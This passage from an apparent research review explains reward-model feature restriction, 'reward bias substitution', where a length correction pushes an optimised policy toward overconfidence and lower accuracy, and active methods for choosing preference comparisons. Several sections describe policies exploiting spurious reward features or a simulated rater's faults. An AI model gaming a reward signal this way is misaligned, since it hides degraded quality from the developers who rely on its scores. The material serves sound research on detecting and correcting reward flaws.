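These experiments show that adding dimensions can hurt a reward model as people actually fit it, but not that a coarser representation is better in principle. If a finer representation keeps all the distinctions of a coarser one, as the theory assumes, a reward model can always ignore the new ones, so the lowest achievable excess loss can't rise. Overfitting to a small sample is unlikely to explain the results on the real datasets, because the researchers used the full dataset for their estimates. The way they fit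 the rewards may explain them instead. For separate reward models, gradient descent may have stopped before finding the best scores. For DPO, the researchers kept the policy fixed and averaged its implied rewards within each group of indistinguishable answers, so they didn't look for the best reward at each dimension.

### When restriction helps

A short list of features is most useful when comparisons are scarce and the designers already know most of what people want. Removing irrelevant features greatly improved Tien and colleagues' reaching robot, and Go and colleagues got stable rewards with 14 weights and 10,000 comparisons. For Katz and colleagues' drivers, the advantage quickly disappeared when the list didn't fit the person. Asking people which features matter to them can help designers find features the list is missing.

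The strength of the optimisation also seems to matter. Go and colleagues picked the best of 16 answers, so they could only select answers the chatbot would already give. The rubric experiments used reinforcement learning, and the medical model whose answers got worse had no KL penalty. A strong enough penalty restored its answers, but only by stopping it from learning. Leaving a quality off the list may do little harm when the policy hardly changes, but a strongly optimised policy can sacrifice that quality to earn more points.

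When developers know of a spurious feature but not every relevant one, using ties is less drastic than deleting features. Ties reduce the weight on the spurious feature, and the reward model can still learn qualities that nobody thought to list. However, people must find pairs that really are equally good, which takes up the effort they saved on choosing features.

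## Telling a removed bias from a relocated one

The usual way to check whether a reward model has been corrected for length bias is to score a fixed set of test answers and see whether length still predicts the score. Lamparth and colleagues show that a correction can pass this check and still lead to a worse policy, because the policy may exploit a different feature. They call this reward bias substitution.

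### How removing one bias can expose another

Suppose a reward model adds up three features of an answer, each measured in standard deviations from the average:

r = 1 × length + 0.5 × confidence + 1 × quality

The true reward is quality alone, so length and confidence are spurious. In the chatbot's answers before training, length has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence, because hedging makes answers longer. It has a correlation of +0.3 with quality, because longer answers are slightly more thorough. Confidence and quality are uncorrelated.

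If the features follow a normal distribution, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength 1 shifts each feature's average by that feature's own weight, plus the sum of every other feature's weight times its correlation with that feature.

| Reward used in training | Length | Confidence | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +1.05 | 0 | +1.30 |
| Length term removed | +0.05 | +0.50 | +1.00 |

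The correction almost eliminates the extra length, but confidence rises and quality falls. The weight on confidence was 0.5 both before and after the correction. It had no visible effect before because the reward for length favoured long, hedged answers, and the hedging cancelled it out.

If length has weight a and correlation ρ with confidence, removing the length term changes average confidence by −ρa/β, where β is the strength of the KL penalty. Confidence therefore rises only if ρ is negative. With a positive correlation, the same correction would reduce both biases.

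Some evidence suggests that real features are linked in the harmful direction. Lamparth and colleagues cite research showing that language models can write longer answers when unsure, and reward models tend to penalise hedging. They also analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and the post. A length penalty might therefore encourage sycophancy too. But the link is only a correlation, and it did not appear when the models gave a separate verdict on who was at fault.

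### Measuring a bias and subtracting it

Lamparth and colleagues define a reward model's linear reliance on a list of features φ₁, …, φ_K as the weights g₁, …, g_K that minimise

average of (r − g₁φ₁ − … − g_Kφ_K)²

over the test data. These are the coefficients of an ordinary regression of the score on the features. The standard correction for feature i subtracts its part of the regression:

r′ = r − gᵢφᵢ

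Rerunning the regression on the same data gives a coefficient of zero for feature i and leaves the other coefficients unchanged, so the check on the targeted feature passes by construction.

But the coefficients can change with the data. Suppose a reward model adds one point per 100 tokens up to 300 tokens and nothing after that. In a test set of answers under 300 tokens, the coefficient is one point per 100 tokens. Subtracting that amount removes the bias among those answers, but an 800-token answer now scores five points less than an equally good 300-token answer. In one of Lamparth and colleagues' simulations, moving the average length in the test data by 1.5 standard deviations changed the coefficient from 1.0 to −1.4. The correction based on the first test set lowered the true reward, while the one based on the second raised it.

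### What a correction can do

Whether a correction removes a bias or relocates it depends on how the optimised policy changes when the corrected reward replaces the original. Lamparth and colleagues look at the average true reward and the average of each spurious feature that the correction did not target.

| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
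|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The definition of "substitution" counts a change in either direction, so the right-hand column also includes corrections that happen to reduce a second bias. This is broader than the word's ordinary meaning. In the example above, confidence rises and quality falls, which is also harmful substitution in the ordinary sense.

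### Why a fixed test set can't separate the outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed test distribution can reliably distinguish among success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection, even if the score uses the true reward of every test answer. The proof gives four cases that look identical in the test data but have different outcomes.

The four cases differ only in their starting policy. In each, the learned reward is length + confidence + quality, the true reward is quality, and the correction removes length. The three features are uncorrelated in the test data. The table follows the proof's construction with β = 1, but reverses the sign of the correlation between length and confidence so that confidence rises.

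| Length's correlation with confidence | Length's correlation with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The test answers, their features, their true rewards and their learned rewards are the same in every row, so any score calculated from them is the same too. The missing information is which features occur together in the policy's own answers. Knowing the true reward doesn't provide it, and neither does adding more features or more test answers from the same distribution.

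The proof applies only if the test data differ from the starting policy's answers. If the test answers come from that policy and β is known, a developer can estimate the outcome without training anything by weighting each answer in proportion to e^(r/β). This works poorly when optimisation is strong. With β = 0.1, an answer that scores one point higher gets about 22,000 times the weight, so the estimate may depend on one or two answers.

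The theorem also shows only that test scores can mislead, not that they usually do. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on a fixed benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well best-of-n selection worked and 0.61 with how well reinforcement learning did. A benchmark score is therefore useful evidence about a reward model, but weak evidence that a particular correction succeeded.

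### What evidence is enough

A second theorem states that the outcome can be identified from the answers of two optimised policies, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. This is almost true by definition, because the outcomes are defined by how the true reward and the spurious features differ between those policies. Anyone who can measure these differences can find the outcome in the table.

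The theorem assumes that the developer knows the true reward and which features are spurious. In practice, a developer has to use human judgements or a factual test in place of the true reward, and a list of suspected features in place of the full set of spurious ones. Developers can use the theorem to decide where to measure, but their measurements can still be wrong.

### A length penalty that made answers worse

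Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in a real language model by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. They subtracted λ points from an answer's reward for every 100 tokens it contained. They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained with four random seeds at each setting.

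They then tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions without answer choices. For TriviaQA, the policies also had to state the probability that each answer was right.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
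| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, and MMLU accuracy hardly changed. But at λ = 8 the policy got more trivia questions wrong, expressed more confidence, and became worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Sycophancy, measured by how often the policy abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, did not change significantly.

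The runs without a penalty are an important control because reinforcement learning can cause overconfidence by itself. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that this overconfidence is a structural consequence of rewarding whole answers for being correct. Here, training with λ = 0 barely changed confidence or accuracy, so the penalty must have caused the damage.

It is less clear whether substitution caused the damage. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points at λ = 0 to 43 points at λ = 8, but 15 of the 19 added points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty removed hedges and that the reward model favoured the more confident answers that remained, but they did not directly test whether the reward model relied more on confidence in the new policy's answers. The size of the drop in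 accuracy is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 52% for TriviaQA at λ = 8.

The stronger penalty also overcorrected the length bias. Training without a penalty lengthened the average answer by only 12 tokens, while λ = 8 made it 22 tokens shorter than before training. At λ = 4, length returned to roughly its original level, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were at or near the limit of statistical significance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a strong length penalty can do hidden harm, but weaker evidence that removing only the bias would. However, the 256-token limit on answers during training may have concealed a stronger bias towards long answers.

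Lamparth and colleagues point to an earlier test of the same kind of penalty on three other language models. Answer quality still declined late in training, and the policies became too ready to refuse requests. The test didn't compare their refusals with those of a policy trained without the penalty, so the penalty may not have caused the excess refusals.

### Two published corrections, tested again

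The researchers in that experiment chose a fixed number for the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published methods that estimate the correction from data. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it. Fein and colleagues remove a direction in the reward model's internal representation that distinguishes long from short answers to the same prompt.

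A 1-billion-parameter Llama wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each of five reward models picked the best one, once before correction and once after. The table shows the average correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt, for general instructions. It also shows how often a judge preferred the corrected model's choice to the original's, after adjusting for length.

| Reward model | Correlation, original | After curve correction | After direction removal | Win rate, curve correction | Win rate, direction removal |
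|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

When the researchers pooled answers to all the prompts, the curve correction reduced the average size of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But within prompts, the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and three reward models switched from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones.

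A length correction fitted across all prompts can introduce a bias because prompts differ in their typical answer length and score. Suppose requests for essays get 500-token answers that score 5, factual questions get 50-token answers that score 1, and length makes no difference among answers to the same prompt. The trend across all answers is about 0.9 points per 100 tokens. Subtracting it creates a bias against the longer of two essays, although the original scores had no length bias.

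On school maths problems, the curve correction had the opposite effect and left all five reward models favouring longer answers. The AllenAI model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, while accuracy for the other four changed by less than a percentage point.

A developer could have caught much of this failure without optimising a policy, by calculating the correlation with length within prompts from the start. The AllenAI model is better evidence for the theorem. Removing a direction brought its within-prompt correlation close to zero, yet the judge preferred the choices the model made before the removal. A better test of length alone would have missed this, although nobody measured which other features changed.

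The comparison isn't neutral, since Lamparth and Fein helped develop the second method. They also used the curve correction's default settings without tuning it for each reward model, as its developers had done. The correction's win rates were all within two points of 50%. Huang and colleagues had reported improvements in their own tests, including gains of roughly 7 to 9.5 points in length-adjusted win rate from training policies on the corrected scores.

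*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) found a similar reversal in a learned score that had favoured shorter answers. A length correction weakened the correlation between score and length from −0.58 to −0.26 among correct answers, but changed it from −0.32 to +0.22 among incorrect ones. In one set of training runs, the policy's answers became 35% shorter without the correction and 34% longer with it. Both effects concern length, so this is evidence that corrections can overshoot, not that they substitute a different bias.

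### Thirty papers without enough evidence

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported enough to establish that a correction had succeeded without side effects.

In five of the papers, at least one correction lowered the estimated true reward in some setting. For two of these, the evidence came from the new tests of the curve and direction methods. In another, Singhal and colleagues tried to balance long and short answers in the training data, and on RLCD, judges preferred the resulting policy to the standard one only 44% of the time. Twelve other papers reported better policies but did not measure enough of the other spurious features. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the true reward of a policy's answers.

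Some of these methods may work well despite the missing evidence. Li and colleagues (2026), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, report that their method reduces biases towards length, sycophancy and particular formats while improving results on several benchmarks. Lamparth and colleagues leave the method's outcome undetermined because the experiments don't distinguish bias removal from a general improvement. Still, none of the 30 papers measured confidence in the policy's answers, which is one of the features a length correction seems most likely to affect.

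### What a careful evaluation would report

To show that a correction works, a developer would need to optimise policies against both the original and the corrected reward model, using best-of-n selection or a short run of reinforcement learning. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting:

- the change in true reward, estimated by a judge or test that is independent of the reward model
- changes in features the correction did not target, including at least confidence and sycophancy for a length correction
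- the spread of the reward model's scores before and after the correction
- results for at least two starting policies from different model families
- results for corrections fitted to different sources of data, such as human and AI judgements

The spread of the scores matters because subtracting a feature usually reduces it, which has the same effect as a stronger KL penalty. In the first example, if the features are uncorrelated in the test data, removing length reduces the standard deviation of the scores from 1.5 to 1.12. Scaling the corrected reward back up to 1.5 raises average quality after training from 1.00 to 1.34, slightly more than the 1.30 achieved with the original reward. Confidence also rises further, from 0.50 to 0.67. Rescaling therefore changes the correction's classification from harmful substitution to success with a side effect. Ranking accuracy can't be used to detect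 this difference, because rescaling doesn't change the rankings.

If the true reward falls, the developer can try subtracting only part of the feature. If a partial correction beats the original reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the feature may have been a useful stand-in for something people want.

Even a full report of this kind covers only the features on the developer's list. Lamparth and colleagues cite an independent audit of the Skywork model from their length experiment. It found that the model rewarded 10 of 17 suspected features that a language-model judge rated unfavorably, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official. A longer list catches more of these but also produces more false alarms. With ten independent features and a 5% significance level for each, there is a 40% chance that at least one will seem to change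 by luck. Averages can also hide changes, for example if half the answers become more confident and the other half less.

The estimate of true reward has a similar weakness, because any one test covers only part of what people want. In the length experiment, a developer who checked only answer length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked.

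## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

Active querying changes which comparisons people label, whereas penalties, feature lists and length corrections work with a given set of labelled comparisons. After each answer or batch of answers, an algorithm works out which reward functions still fit the data, then picks the next comparison so that either answer will rule out as many of them as possible.

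### One round with two features

In the earlier table-clearing example, the robot receives a penalty of a for each plate left and b for each plate broken, and the two preferences put the ratio b/a between 2 and 15. Suppose every ratio in that range is equally likely, and the algorithm can present a choice between leaving k plates on the table and breaking one. The person will choose to break the plate if the ratio is below k.

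| Plates left (k) | Chance that the person would rather break one | Information in the answer (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 |
| 3 | 8% | 0.39 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.78 |
| 8 | 46% | 1.00 |
| 20 | 100% | 0 |

An answer that was equally likely to go either way gives one bit of information, so the question about eight plates is almost ideal. If the person would leave the eight plates, the ratio is between 8 and 15, and the next question should be about 11 or 12 plates. Otherwise the ratio is between 2 and 8, and the next question should be about five. Four questions chosen this way always place the ratio between two neighbouring whole numbers. Starting at three plates and adding one each time could take twelve questions.

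With more features, the best comparison is the one whose boundary cuts the cone of weights that fit the data into two equally likely parts. Measuring those parts exactly is impractical in hundreds of dimensions. An algorithm can instead sample reward functions that fit the data and look for the comparison on which they split most evenly.

### Information gain and disagreement

Real answers are noisy, which complicates the choice. An algorithm may be unable to predict an answer because the fitting reward functions disagree, or because they all agree that the two outcomes are about equally good. Asking teaches something only in the first case. Expected information gain tells the cases apart:

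gain = H(average of the predicted probabilities) − average of H(each predicted probability)

Here H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable an answer is. If every reward function gives A a 50% chance of winning, the gain is zero. If half of them give A a 95% chance and the other half 5%, the average is still 50%, but the gain is 0.71 bits. The calculation needs a representative sample of the reward functions that fit the data, and each must give realistic probabilities.

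Ensemble disagreement requires only a few separately trained reward models. The algorithm picks the pair for which their predicted winners vary most, ignoring how confident the models are. If half of them give A a 51% chance of winning and the other half give it 49%, they disagree as much as possible about the winner, but the answer would provide only about 0.0003 bits of information. Picking the pair whose predicted probabilities vary most avoids this problem. Both versions require the models to make different predictions where data are scarce, and models with the same pretraining may not.

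Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tried choosing questions by information gain, disagreement and plain entropy, each with five ways of estimating uncertainty. Only information gain matched or beat random questions with all five.

### Optimal design and near-ties

Statisticians have a much older approach called optimal experimental design. If the reward is a weighted sum, the following matrix summarises how much a set of comparisons reveals about the weights:

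M = Σᵢ σ(gᵢ)(1 − σ(gᵢ)) zᵢzᵢᵀ

Here zᵢ is the difference between the features of the two outcomes in pair i, and gᵢ is the gap between their rewards. The inverse of M approximates the remaining uncertainty. A D-optimal design chooses pairs that minimise the volume of the region where the weights probably lie. A G-optimal design minimises the largest uncertainty about any pair's gap. If the robot's runs so far differed in plates left but hardly at all in breakages, both designs would favour pairs that differ in breakages.

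These designs don't need a sample of reward functions, but they do need fixed features and a reward close to a weighted sum. The matrix also depends on the unknown gaps, because the factor σ(g)(1 − σ(g)) falls from 0.25 for a tie to 0.045 for a gap of 3. The algorithm therefore has to use its current estimates of the gaps. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that such methods often rely on local approximations to the reward model. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) applies a related approach to chatbots. Developers generate more answers than they can afford to label, and the method uses a criterion derived from error bounds to select the pairs to send to annotators.

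Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that D- and G-optimal designs consider how wide each confidence interval is but not where it lies. Suppose the estimated gap is 5 ± 3 for one pair and 0.2 ± 1 for another. The interval for the first pair is wider, but it lies entirely above zero, so the order of the two outcomes is already clear. The order of the second pair is still open. Zhao and Jun's simpler algorithm asks about the pair with the largest value of

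margin of error − |estimated gap|

which is −2 for the first pair and 0.8 for the second.

They prove that this can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In their example, each of d pairs depends on a different feature, and every weight is 1 except for one small weight ε. A rule based only on width needs on the order of d/ε² answers, because it keeps selecting pairs whose order is already clear. The near-tie rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 features and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 answers compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

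The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the given features and that no pair is exactly tied. Zhao and Jun also have a more elaborate algorithm with a guarantee for any pool of comparisons that meets these conditions. It has to repeat all its chosen comparisons at the end, because its confidence interval formula is valid only if earlier answers did not influence the choice of comparisons.

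Both algorithms try to put every pair in the right order, but misordering two nearly equal outcomes loses almost no true reward, so labels on near-ties may improve a reward model's accuracy more than they improve the policy. Zhao and Jun leave open how the model's accuracy affects the policy.

### How much the answers can teach

However clever the selection rule, a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. Suppose a developer has a pool of n unlabelled comparisons and wants to settle all of them. By Cover's formula, a weighted sum of d features can produce C(n, d) patterns of answers. Each question divides the patterns that remain into two groups, and in the worst case the answer leaves the larger one. No method can therefore guarantee to settle the pool with fewer than log₂ C(n, d) answers. For a pool of 10,000 comparisons, the minimum is:

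| Features | Fewest answers that could settle the pool | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 444 | 4% |
| 500 | 2,855 | 29% |
| 5,000 | 9,999 | 99.99% |

With 50 features, well-chosen comparisons could cut the labelling people do by more than 90%. Ten times as many features raise the minimum number of comparisons by a factor of 6.4, so the labelling required still grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. With 5,000 features, choosing comparisons well saves almost no labelling. The first premise of the argument therefore still holds under active querying, although in a weaker form.

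Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, give a version of this limit for ranking. They assume that each object has a known position in a d-dimensional space and that a person prefers objects closer to some ideal point. For 100 objects in two dimensions, their formula gives about 12 million possible rankings, so identifying the right one takes at least 24 answers. An algorithm that picks pairs at random needs about 3,500 of the 4,950 possible pairs for even a 50% chance of determining the whole ranking, because it may miss the few pairs that distinguish neighbouring rankings.

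Jamieson and Nowak's simple algorithm goes through the pairs in sequence and asks only about those that earlier answers leave ambiguous. For n objects in d dimensions, it needs on average a constant multiple of d log n answers, which is close to the minimum. Some arrangements of the objects may require at least n − 1 answers, because no available question splits the remaining rankings evenly.

Mistakes also raise the minimum number of answers. If people give the wrong answer 10% of the time, each answer carries at most 0.53 bits, so reliably settling the pool with 50 features takes at least about 835 answers instead of 444. At a 25% error rate, it takes at least about 2,350.

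Knowing something about the reward in advance lowers the minimum number of answers needed. If only 10 of 500 features matter, a weighted sum can produce at most about 2¹⁷⁰ patterns, so the minimum falls from 2,855 answers to 170 or fewer. Identifying the ten features accounts for about 68 of those 170 bits.

### Tracking uncertainty in a large network

All of this assumes that the algorithm knows which reward functions still fit the data, and this is hard to determine for a neural network. A standard way to describe the uncertainty is a covariance matrix, which records how the plausible values of each pair of weights vary together. The matrix has 25 million entries for 5,000 weights and 10¹⁸ entries for a billion weights.

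Zhou and Biyik therefore track uncertainty in only 200 directions. They first train the network on a small set of comparisons, record how its weights move, and extract the 200 directions that account for most of the movement. They then describe any candidate network by its position along these directions, so the covariance matrix now has 40,000 entries. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter, a method long used to track moving objects from noisy measurements, updates the estimated position and its uncertainty. The algorithm can then draw 100 plausible reward models and calculate the information gain of each possible question.

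Zhou and Biyik tested this on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 questions per task and computer-generated answers. On average across the tasks, the reward models predicted new answers at least as well as those from four other methods, and training was about five times as fast as for an ensemble of five networks. It was faster partly because the filter uses only the newest answer, while the other methods retrained on all the answers each time.

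Despite the better predictions, policies performed about equally well with all the active methods. All the methods predicted poorly when the labels came from a crowd of human annotators. Zhou and Biyik designed the filter for one person's preferences, and it can't represent two separate groups of plausible rewards. They also say it is unclear whether the approach would work for reward models the size of large language models. The filter is built to track uncertainty only along its 200 directions, so a rival objective that lies outside them never prompts a question.

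### Results with language models

The largest reported saving comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), in which Google DeepMind trained a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 answers, and the algorithm chose one of the 120 possible pairs for labelling. The reward model had 100 small scoring networks on top of a shared language model. Each network combined a fixed random part with a trainable part, so the networks' scores differed until training on comparisons brought them together. The algorithm picked the pair for which the predicted probabilities varied most across the networks.

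One prompt asked whether a remark about water-rich foods was positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

With fewer than 20,000 labels, this system matched a conventional one trained on 200,000. But the conventional system collected all its comparisons from the original model before training began, while the new one updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. The new system also modified the training signal, which stopped performance from collapsing. A version with these improvements but randomly chosen pairs also did much better than the conventional system, so only part of the tenfold reduction in labels comes from choosing which pairs to compare.

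The labels in the experiment came from a simulated rater rather than people. The rater was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human judgements. It also judged the final policies, so we can't tell from the results whether the policy learned to exploit the rater's faults. Asghari and colleagues also give a much larger figure, a 1,000-fold reduction in the labels needed, but they extrapolated it by fitting curves to their results and extending them to a million labels for the new system and a billion for the conventional one.

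*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared selection rules on a more varied pool of answers. Thirty language models from 12 families answered each prompt, each rule picked one pair, and another language model judged it. The researchers then used the comparisons to train a reward model and, separately, a policy with DPO. The table shows the percentage-point gains over the starting model on a reward-model benchmark and on the average of four policy tests.

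| How the rule picks a pair | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +27.8 | +4.6 |
| Most uncertain comparison | +29.7 | +1.6 |
| Two answers that may be the best (Double Thompson Sampling) | +22.4 | +2.3 |
| A probable best and a probable worst answer | +31.2 | +12.7 |
| Largest gap that is still plausible | +33.9 | +12.0 |

The researchers devised the last two rules themselves. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by these rules beat policies trained on 60,000 random ones. Reward models benefited less, needing about 40,000 chosen comparisons to match those trained on the full original dataset. The rules reduce only the amount of labelling, because 30 models had to answer every prompt.

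Picking the most uncertain comparison produced worse policies than picking at random. It produced slightly better reward models, but Melikidze and colleagues consider that difference to be within noise. They suggest that pairs with a clear difference in quality give a less noisy training signal. This seems to contradict the case for near-ties, but Zhao and Jun's theory assumes that the reward model has the right form and that all noise follows the Bradley–Terry model. Answers of very different quality also tend to differ in more features, so one label can reveal more about the weights even though its outcome is easier to guess.

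The policy scores need some caution because another rule, which used no judgements, produced the best policy (+13.7) but the worst reward model (+10.0). It always paired an answer from a large Qwen model with one from a tiny Qwen model and assumed that the large model's was better. Much of the benefit of large gaps may therefore come from teaching the policy to write like a stronger model, which requires little information about anyone's preferences.

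*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from selecting comparisons. The team trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO, collecting new comparisons as each policy changed. They selected the prompts where the policy's answers were least predictable, then the pairs of answers with the largest predicted gap in reward. This method did not clearly improve win rates over random selection, and each round took about 20 times as long. They suggest that pretrained models need little steering, and that a policy's own fresh answers are informative enough without selection.

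The rule did seem to prevent some collapses. When Gemma 2B learned to avoid harmful answers, random selection lowered its average score on general tests by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, because some runs failed badly. With active selection, the score hardly changed. The differences were much smaller for the stronger models.

Oh and colleagues tested only one rule, which uses a gap predicted by a single model and so doesn't measure uncertainty about the reward. The two answers in each comparison also came from the same small policy and may have differed little in quality, whereas Melikidze and colleagues could pair a strong model's answer with a weak one's. The result is good evidence against assuming that every selection rule will beat random selection, but weaker evidence against the approach Asghari and colleagues used.

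### Asking about the features themselves

A comparison reveals which outcome someone prefers but not why. Each answer gives at most one bit of information, and asking for the reason can provide more. If ten of 500 features matter, identifying them takes 68 bits and therefore at least 68 comparisons, but a person could name them in one sentence.

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, tested this idea with a mushroom-choosing task. Each mushroom had six features, such as colour, shape and smell, and each feature had three possible values. Besides asking which of two mushrooms was better, the researchers asked which had the better colour, the better shape and so on, and which features mattered for the choice.

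Their method treats any feature the person doesn't mention as irrelevant to that choice. It swaps the values of that feature between the two mushrooms and keeps the same label. If someone prefers a lightweight green mushroom to a heavy red one because of its colour, they should also prefer a heavy green one to a lightweight red one. The extra comparisons break any accidental link between weight and colour in the training data.

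The number of extra comparisons depends on how many features matter, which Peng and colleagues varied:

| Features that matter | Share | Extra comparisons from one answer, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 17% | 31 |
| 3 of 6 | 50% | 7 |
| 6 of 6 | 100% | 0 |

In simulations with perfect answers, the method learned an accurate reward from fewer comparisons than the standard approach in all three conditions. Its advantage was largest when few features mattered, but it still helped when all six did, because the questions about individual features provided information even without any swaps. The method also did better in a flight-booking task, where GPT-4 was used to identify which of eight features people cared about from their written descriptions.

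The researchers then recruited 36 people for the mushroom task, 12 for each type of question, and the results were similar. But the researchers had trained the participants to apply a given scoring rule instead of their own tastes, so the participants knew exactly which features mattered. People may be much worse at explaining their real preferences.

The effect on effort is also uncertain. People who answered the feature questions took longer than people who only compared mushrooms. Another group answered the feature questions and also wrote a description, but did not take significantly longer despite having more to do. This suggests that the groups were too small to measure time reliably.

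Peng and colleagues also assume that each feature adds to the reward separately. If someone likes heavy mushrooms only when they are green, a question about weight alone has no single right answer. Swapping features is also harder in text. A program can swap the weights of two mushrooms, but it can't easily swap the toxicity of two chatbot answers without changing their other features.

### What querying cannot settle

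Suppose two outcomes differ only in a feature the reward model doesn't receive, such as whether the food is still on the spoon. Every reward function the model can represent gives them the same score, so the expected information gain from comparing them is zero. The algorithm will never select the pair, however much people care about the difference. One safeguard is to also have several people label each of a few random pairs. If they consistently prefer the same outcome in a pair that the model scores as tied, a feature is probably missing.

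Looking for near-ties can make systematic bias in the labels worse. Suppose people favor longer answers as if length added 0.3 points of reward, although it doesn't affect the true reward. They will still usually choose a shorter answer that is better by 2 points, but if it is better by only 0.1, they will choose the longer one about 55% of the time. An algorithm that seeks out near-ties collects mostly labels of the second kind. Liu and colleagues describe a method that chooses both the comparison and the annotator, which could help if some annotators don't share the bias.

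Querying also fails if two features never vary separately in the pool, like size and colour in the two-cube experiment. Someone has to create a new pair in which the larger cube has the other colour, or ask people directly whether size or colour matters.

The policy can supply new outcomes to compare as it changes, and Tien and colleagues tried this in an exploratory experiment. They trained a reward model and a policy on their original data, then took ten new runs from the policy. They labelled all 45 pairs among the new runs and every pair of a new run with an original one. They added these comparisons to the data, trained both models a little further, and repeated the process 50 times. The reward model's test error stayed very low, but the policy still performed poorly.

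This result is a reason not to rely on fresh comparisons alone, since the labels covered the behaviour that the reward model was overrating. But the experiment doesn't show why the process failed. Each round started from the existing reward model and policy, so both may have been slow to change. The researchers also labelled all the new pairs instead of selecting the most informative ones, so they tested fresh data more than active querying.
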